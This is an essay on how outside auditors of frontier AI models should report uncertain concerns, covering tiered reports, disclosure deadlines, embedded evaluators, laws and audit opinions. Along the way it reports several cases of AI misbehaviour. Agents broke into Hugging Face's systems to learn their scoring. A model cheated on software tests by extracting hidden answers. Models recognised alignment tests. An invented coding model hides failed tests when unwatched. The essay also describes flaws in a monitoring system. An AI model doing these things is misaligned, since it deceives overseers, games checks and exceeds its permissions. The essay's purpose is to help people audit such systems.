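Guidance written for AI evaluators deals more with test results than with suspicions. In February 2026, a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union set out what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state their uncertainties explicitly when they draw conclusions about real-world effects, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. The members had not agreed on what information to share.

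Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible by default, except for details that could help attackers or spoil a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest, and that they report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

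Some of the most useful advice on doubtful findings is about what to report alongside the result. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to report any signs of evaluation awareness and discuss how they might affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release, and the model answered correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs, so a reader who saw only the correct answers would be too reassured.

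OpenAI also wants evaluators to say what kind of claim a test can support. When UK AISI gave models ten times as much text to work with in a hacking exercise, the models' performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. Evaluators should call such a score a lower bound on the model's ability. They should also show how much a result depends on their own decisions, such as whether to count successes that came from cheating.

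*Audit Cards* proposes a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, including who did the work, what access they had, what they assumed and who reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they reviewed mentioned limitations, but mostly in general terms rather than for specific choices of method. Only 12 stated any assumptions, and none described what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model.

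The guidance is weakest where auditors have the most doubt. OpenAI's playbook does not try to settle how to evaluate misalignment. The network's document covers automated tests, mainly of ability, and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and the interpretation of results. The network's members plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, an auditor who suspects that a model is misaligned has to assemble a reporting format from these sources.

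### What a published concern could look like

The entry below is invented. It concerns an imaginary coding model and shows how an auditor could combine these recommendations.

| Part of the entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model may leave failed software tests out of its final report more often when it expects nobody to check its logs. |
| Severity if true | High. Engineers could release faulty software, and safety researchers could miss a failed check. |
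| Likelihood | 20–45% ("unlikely" under ICD 203). |
| Confidence | Low. Our estimate rests on one scenario and 200 runs. |
| Evidence | The model left out a failed test in 9 of 100 runs when we told it that nobody would check, and in 3 of 100 when we told it that somebody would. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 13). |
| Rival explanations | The difference may be chance. Our "nobody will check" instructions were also shorter, and the model may write shorter reports after shorter instructions. |
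| What we did not check | We did not try other kinds of task or look at real users' sessions. The developer gave us only summaries of the model's reasoning. |
| What would settle it | We would run each set of instructions 300 times, with both sets the same length. If the true difference is 6 points, we would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting it. A difference near zero would lead us to withdraw the concern. This entry lapses if the developer retrains the model. |

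An auditor who published only well-supported findings would leave this concern out, because the interval includes zero. Publishing it lets a customer decide to check the model's test logs for a while, which takes little effort. It also gives the developer a specific experiment to run and a way to clear its model if the suspicion is wrong. The row on what the auditor did not check addresses Dye's problem, because readers no longer have to guess whether the auditor looked at real users' sessions.

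Each row should be specific enough for someone to disagree with. "The model may be deceptive" is too vague to test, but a developer can check whether the model leaves out failed tests. "More research would help" is equally unhelpful unless the auditor says which result would raise its concern and which would lower it. A good entry would also say that the likelihood is the auditor's judgement and wasn't calculated from the 200 runs.

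Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting is a burden on auditors who are already short of time. A team with four days to test a model could not write such an entry for every odd transcript. UK AISI reports a suggestion from France's institute that evaluators first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. An auditor could then write full entries for concerns that might change a decision about release or access, and one line for each of the others.

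The auditor should also write the short version itself, for the reason METR gave in its note. For the invented entry, it could read, "We have weak evidence that this model hides failed tests more often when it expects nobody to check. We think this is probably false, but we have not ruled it out." The first sentence includes the words "weak evidence" because a journalist could quote only that sentence.

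## The case for telling developers and regulators more than the public

The invented entry on failed software tests contains no secrets, but many real entries would contain some. A transcript can reveal how a developer trained its model or how an attacker could get past a safeguard. On the third view, an auditor should therefore write different versions of its report for different readers. The developer receives everything, including weak leads. A regulator receives enough to check the developer's response and compare it with other companies. The public receives the conclusions, the auditor's confidence in them, and an account of what the auditor removed or could not examine.

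### What each reader can do with a weak lead

The developer can usually settle a doubtful finding fastest, because it has the training data, the earlier versions of the model and the engineers who built it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, describes two security flaws that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. CAISI at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. After further analysis, its testers combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time.

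An auditor with a high bar for evidence might have dropped these flaws at the first stage, while one that published them immediately might have shown attackers where to start. A private report avoids both mistakes. A false alarm also does less harm in private, because the developer doesn't have to answer for it to customers. However, OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a successful partnership, so it is little evidence of how often weak leads turn out to matter.

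A regulator can compare leads from several companies, which no single developer can do. Suppose a widely used training method may cause models to hide failed tests, and a regulator puts the chance of this at 10%. Auditors at four companies that use the method each look for a particular sign of the behaviour. The sign turns up two-thirds of the time if the method causes the behaviour and one-third of the time if it does not, so seeing it once doubles the odds that it does. The results would change the regulator's estimate as follows.

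| What the auditors report | Odds that the method is at fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One auditor looked and saw the sign | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| All four saw it | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Two saw it and two did not | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Each auditor alone has a suspicion that is probably false, but a regulator who hears from all four has good reason to investigate. The regulator also needs to hear from auditors who looked and saw nothing, as the last row shows. If only the two who saw the sign reported it, the regulator would estimate 31% when the full evidence supports 10%. The calculation assumes that the four results are independent. If all the auditors used the same faulty test, four signs would be little stronger evidence than one.

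METR has made comparisons of this kind without being a regulator. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess each company separately and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The Frontier Risk Report that followed documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some came from public documents and METR's own tests. Companies reported others to METR in private, and a developer working alone would not have had its rivals' reports.

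The public can use an audit's conclusions to decide whether to buy a product or press for a law, but it can do little with raw transcripts. Supporters of tiered reporting argue that the public loses little if auditors leave out trade secrets and instructions for misuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between what a model's owner may want to withhold from the public and what it may want to withhold even from the evaluator. One example of the second kind is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. They can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model.

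Other secrets are harder to separate from the evidence of risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model. For example, if an auditor suspects that a training reward taught a model to deceive, the design of that reward is both a trade secret and the main evidence. The public version of the report could then state the suspicion but not the reason for it, and readers would have to trust the auditor's confidence without seeing what it was based on.

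### Three arrangements from 2026

Early auditors reported their findings only in private. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR later described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. It had signed confidentiality agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had not formally agreed to consider its findings when they decided on release. If METR had finished with an unresolved concern, the developer might have been the only one ever to learn of it.

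By 2026 METR was publishing regularly, on terms that varied by project. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. When METR later assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

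Three larger projects that year each produced private and public reports. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, asked each company which non-public information METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking skills, apparently to learn how the test would score them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI.

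The same two organisations also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They published the results in October, and the terms appear in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face investigation (August) | OpenAI monitoring pilot (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments inside four companies, 16 February to 16 March | Agents' behaviour in one incident, 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July |
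| Access | Most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and company information | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | One researcher from each organisation, with access to code, documents and some staff |
| Who saw the fullest version | Each company, for the report on itself | OpenAI | OpenAI, which received 61 pages |
| Who could redact the public version | Each company, for non-public information about itself | OpenAI, for any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | OpenAI, for sensitive information |
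| Whether the evaluators could disclose redactions | Yes, and METR did so when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | Yes, in agreed wording or through a general statement at the top | Not independently |

Near the top of its May and August reports, METR included a short redaction statement saying that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. If a company had insisted on an important removal and refused to let METR describe it at all, METR could have qualified the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing.

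The August report also shows how much can change between the private and public versions. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. A redaction statement doesn't cover such changes, although a milder tone can alter a reader's impression of an uncertain finding more than a missing paragraph would.

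The public learned least from the October arrangement. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and expected more transparency in future work. They had found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its safeguards for released products, but they had not verified this, so doubts about the system could have given way to doubts about whether the repairs worked.

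The monitoring pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack visited OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI thus agreed to different rules on disclosing redactions for two overlapping projects with the same two organisations, so the three publication dates should not be read as a trend towards secrecy. Security may explain part of the difference, since a detailed account of weaknesses in monitoring could help someone evade it. But that would be a stronger reason to remove the details than to prevent the evaluators from disclosing the removal.

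### How a company could bury a concern

A developer that receives a worrying lead in private may investigate it properly. It may also do nothing, knowing that customers and officials will not ask about a concern they have not heard of. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next project has a reason not to press the matter.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR also let each company withdraw unannounced at any time before the company had approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose that ten companies join such a project, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave. The public report would show a problem at one company in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. Readers could not correct for this, because they would not know that anyone had left. METR disclosed the option and said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".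 The option presumably helped persuade four competing companies to join an unprecedented project.

Redaction statements are a partial remedy, and they work better for conclusions than for unresolved concerns. METR said it used subjective judgement to decide which redactions to note, and it did not qualify its statement when companies removed several details that supported its main claims. An unresolved concern may be too weak to affect an auditor's conclusions. A company could therefore have it removed, and the auditor could still truthfully write, in a redaction statement like METR's, that nothing important was missing.

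An auditor could close this gap by adding to its statement that the company removed, say, three unresolved concerns, one of which would be severe if true. This would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers no useful information. It would resemble the count of omitted claims that would make a high evidence bar fairer, except that here the company removed the items, not the auditor.

A second remedy is to require auditors to list what they did not check. Wijk and colleagues do this in the August report. They say their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They also say they had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. And they could not run the internal model at the centre of the incident.

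OpenAI accepted a similar duty in its later agreement with Apollo Research, according to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the project.

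The same agreement has an unusual rule for what staff say in conversation, a common source of weak leads. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which keeps rumours out of the public version. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Neither remedy compels the developer to act on the concern. Sending a copy to a regulator would help, because the regulator could require the developer to explain its inaction. Where no regulator receives reports, the auditor needs another way to put pressure on the developer, and the usual proposal is to publish the concern after a deadline.

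### Deadlines in accounting and software security

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes part of each inspection report, including the faults its inspectors found in particular audits. It withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality control, which is the firm's general system for making sure its audits are sound. The board publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date.

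This gives the firm a reason to fix a problem quickly, and the board decides whether the firm has succeeded. The October pilot had no outside body to judge the repairs, so OpenAI's word was the only evidence that they worked. But the accounting rule can delay publication for years. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, from a May 2008 report. A frontier developer may have replaced the model several times in three years. Even 12 months is a long delay when, as METR wrote in May 2026, the plausible robustness of rogue deployments could increase substantially within months.

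Software security uses shorter limits. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. It allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Project Zero reported in 2019 that makers had met its deadline for about 96% of the flaws they had fixed.

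In 2025 Project Zero began a trial that could suit AI audits well. About a week after it reports a flaw, it publicly names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The public learns that a problem is pending and when to expect news, while attackers learn very little.

AI companies and researchers have begun to borrow from this practice. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that developers set up a dedicated channel for flaw reports, publish a disclosure policy, accept anonymous reports and promise not to take legal action against those who report. When OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September 2026, it asked for time to address findings before they are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The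 protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include publication and responsible disclosure periods and a procedure for resolving disputes.

A suspicion about a model differs from a software flaw in ways that affect disclosure. A security researcher can often test a product without the maker's permission, which makes the threat to publish credible. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot publish unless the contract allows it, so the contract has to include the disclosure deadline from the start. Some information also stays dangerous after the deadline, such as a method for extracting help with a biological weapon, which may work on the next model too. An auditor should not release it merely because 90 days have passed.

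A software maker can usually confirm a reported flaw within days by reproducing it, but a concern about an AI model may remain unresolved at the deadline despite honest effort. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents that would trace misbehaviour back to its origins in training, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. What the auditor publishes at the deadline would therefore have to depend on whether the concern has been resolved, and how. If the developer has shown that the concern was false, the auditor could keep it private or publish it as withdrawn. If the developer has fixed the problem and the auditor has checked the fix, the auditor could publish a short account of the problem and the fix. If the concern is still open, the auditor would publish how severe it is, how confident the auditor is in it and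 what the developer has done so far, but withhold any details that would help an attacker.

The developer should not decide which of these applies. In accounting the board decides, and in an AI audit the auditor could, with appeals going to a third party that both sides had agreed on in advance.

### Embedded evaluators and their funding

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, ideally with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators would see many more weak leads than an auditor who tests a finished model for a few days, so rules on who may read which findings matter more for them.

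Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports, that it routinely redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The monitoring pilot, published two weeks later, did not meet that description, though OpenAI had agreed its terms months before.

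To keep trade secrets from leaking, companies considered barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would also make it harder for anyone to notice that two companies had the same weak sign. The middle tier would then lose its main advantage, unless a regulator or some other body received the private reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests but cannot share results about purely internal models with the public, according to thezvi. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

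Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. This control operates before anyone writes a report, so evaluators cannot mention in a redaction statement a lead they never found because they were not allowed to speak to the employee who knew about it.

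Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Such fear could weaken a private tier, which depends on people being willing to pass on doubts they cannot prove.

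More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter in September on what embedded evaluators need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This last condition would make some unresolved concerns public, because disagreement between competent people who have seen the same evidence suggests that the evidence does not settle the matter.

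The letter allows payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. It rules out ownership by a frontier developer and other significant business with one. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The direct payment could meet the letter's conditions, but the joint business group is hard to reconcile with them. A consultancy with other contracts at stake has a reason to report an uncertain concern only in the private version.

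Nonprofits also have ties to developers. METR was unpaid, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. Wijk and colleagues disclosed this and said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. Funding for the rest came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases from the developers.

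*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the organisations behind the open letter are too closely connected with the industry, and with effective altruism charities, to count as independent. Its examples include a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. These links make it more likely that several evaluators share assumptions about which concerns are plausible, though they don't show that anyone altered a finding. A regulator who compares these evaluators' reports should therefore not treat them as fully independent evidence.

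### What laws and voluntary commitments require

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a version of the tiered report. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and give the state's attorney general access to the full text on request. The auditor would have had to assess compliance, identify any breaches and evaluate the developer's internal controls. The bill did not require the auditor to list concerns it could neither confirm nor dismiss.

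California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is a legal counterpart to METR's redaction statement, except that the developer writes it. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply to a developer that conceals a serious doubt, but the law doesn't specify how an outside evaluator should report one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow SB 53 closely and doesn't require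 an outside audit either.

Two other California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. These bodies would have sent aggregate reports to the attorney general and the legislature each year, which could have left out doubts about a single model. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

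The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving a regulator the middle tier. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered. They attach any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control of publication. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They also have to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. But the Code does not require the outside evaluator to state its own unresolved concerns, and a strict confidentiality agreement could prevent the developer from attaching the evaluator's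 report.

American companies have also made a voluntary commitment at the federal level. In the accord that President Trump presented at the White House in September 2026, he encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported that it had not been settled who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have or to whom they would report. Until lawmakers or regulators settle these questions, each developer and its auditor will decide by contract who learns of an uncertain finding.

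## The case for a qualified conclusion or none

Many people will read little more than the overall conclusion of an audit report, whichever version they receive. On the fourth view, auditors should therefore let their doubts affect that conclusion as well as the individual findings. They can give a qualified conclusion, which includes a stated exception or condition, or they can issue a disclaimer of opinion, stating that the evidence does not allow a conclusion.

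Small doubts about individual findings can add up to a large doubt about the overall conclusion. Suppose an auditor identifies nine ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and is 97% confident that each poses little risk. If the nine judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.97⁹, or about 76%. Someone who reads only "low risk overall" would not know about the roughly one-in-four chance that at least one judgement is wrong. If all nine rest on the same tests, the chance of any error is closer to 3%, but a model that recognised those tests could make all nine findings wrong.

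### Four opinions on a set of accounts

Financial auditors have a standard way to express such doubts. Under International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) and its American counterpart, AS 3105, they choose an opinion based on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor cannot tell, and on whether the problem is material (large enough to influence readers' decisions) and pervasive (undermining the accounts as a whole). The table gives an AI equivalent of each opinion for an imaginary developer who claims that its coding model reports failed software tests honestly.

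| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | What an AI auditor could write |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects. | "The evidence supports the developer's claim." |
| Qualified | There is a material error or a material gap in the evidence, but it is not pervasive. | "The evidence supports the claim, except for sessions longer than an hour, which we could not test." |
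| Adverse | The accounts contain errors that are material and pervasive. | "The claim is false. The model hid failed tests in most kinds of task." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive. | "The model recognised so many of our tests that we cannot say whether the claim is true." |

An auditor who has found pervasive errors must give an adverse opinion and may not disclaim an opinion instead to spare the client. Apollo Research came close to an adverse opinion when it advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. A going-concern warning, in which an auditor expresses doubt that a company will survive, differs from both because it can accompany an unqualified opinion.

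Accountants also distinguish between two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor tests records and confirms balances with outsiders, then states that, in their opinion, the accounts are fair. Limited assurance comes from a lighter review, mostly questions to managers and analysis of the figures, and the reviewer says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

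An AI auditor giving limited assurance might write that it tested a model for three weeks and saw no sign of hidden failures. To give reasonable assurance, it would need to do enough work to say that the model reports failures honestly. For example, it might reproduce the developer's tests, examine real sessions and confirm that it tested the model customers use.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows terms from financial auditing for four grades that apply to a whole AI system. The lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the other three describe how well a system complies with good practice when access is adequate. The researchers tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and one that helps allocate housing assistance, neither of which is a frontier model. Their scale has no obvious grade for an auditor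 who had enough access but could not interpret what they saw, a common difficulty with frontier models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Each level adds to the access and work of the one below.

| Level | Access | Work | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
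| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, including their reasoning, and some internal information about it | Test for dangerous abilities, try to defeat safeguards, read documents and interview key staff | The company's statements are true, and its staff do what its documents describe |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with deeper access to important systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests, look for deliberate underperformance and check that the tested model is the one in use | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
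| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Monitor systems continuously, review major decisions as they happen and look for undisclosed training | The monitoring works, and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access to hardware, model weights and training data, with inspections at short notice | Use several independent teams to verify hardware and records, and try to defeat the verification itself | Nobody is using a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

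At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They still recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year, though in January 2026 they did not consider the higher levels feasible yet. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side must expect the other to cheat.

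Some argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. Under those standards, however, an auditor whose client withholds evidence may have to qualify the opinion, disclaim an opinion or resign, but the refusal alone does not justify an adverse opinion. This more cautious rule seems better for AI too, since a company may refuse access to protect a trade secret. But it only works if a disclaimer has negative consequences for the company. Otherwise, a developer that expected bad results could withhold the evidence.

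An assurance level describes a whole audit, while confidence describes the evidence for one finding. Brundage and colleagues blur this distinction when they define a level as the auditor's confidence in its conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor who watches a model write a working exploit, and then runs the exploit, can be almost certain that the model has that ability. An AAL-3 auditor with years of access may have only a weak suspicion about the model's motives. The level matters most for reassuring findings, which require wide access. A report should therefore give the level once, near the overall conclusion, and the confidence beside each finding.

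### METR's agreement with Anthropic in 2025

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of their co-authors work at METR. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

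METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. One significant issue was that Anthropic relied heavily on alignment tests, although the models might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. METR thought this cast meaningful doubt on part of the argument but did not affect the main conclusion, because the models' abilities were so limited. In accounting terms, the review was closer to an unqualified opinion with comments than to a qualified one.

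But METR had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power went into training than for earlier models. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to a list of questions, to check those answers for misrepresentation. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one, who gave no substantially different account.

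Even an answer given in good faith can be wrong. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have been much less likely to catch a deliberate and consistent lie than this mistake.

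An auditor who took the fourth view would have made the conclusion conditional, for example by writing that the risk was low "if Anthropic's answers to our questions are accurate". METR stated its agreement without that condition in its executive summary, though it described its reliance on the company elsewhere. The omission probably mattered little in 2025, since METR had its own measurements showing that the models struggled with long tasks. It would matter more for a model capable of serious sabotage. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was useful, but Anthropic had still chosen or written most of the information.

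### A failed measurement and an overall conclusion

An auditor can reject its main measurement and still reach an overall conclusion, as METR did in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considered none of its three estimates of the model's time horizon robust, because they ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of skilled work) to over 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) depending on how it treated cheating.

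METR could not settle the question by choosing the middle figure, about 71 hours. It had reached that figure by discarding the runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This left no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the numbers barely usable, so in this case press coverage did convey the doubt.

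Even so, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

Those grounds are weaker than a successful measurement would have been. Arguing from the trend means assuming that the new model is not an exception, which METR was partly trying to find out. But giving no conclusion would have withheld a reasonable judgement from readers. METR handled this fairly well by putting the failed measurement and the broader judgement in the same paragraph. A shorter version could have combined them in one sentence: "We think this model is not far ahead of its rivals, but our main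 test could not confirm it."

METR also warned readers not to treat the whole evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. An assurance level would convey part of this warning more briefly, but AALs have no separate label for a developer's power to block publication.

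### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before Anthropic published the card. The model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo needed further experiments, which it expected would take a long time to develop. In the summary it co-wrote for the card, Apollo advised readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

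This was an honest response to a problem that more runs of the same tests would not have solved, but it may have left out useful evidence. Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, and how reassuring that is depends on how many runs the model did not recognise as tests.

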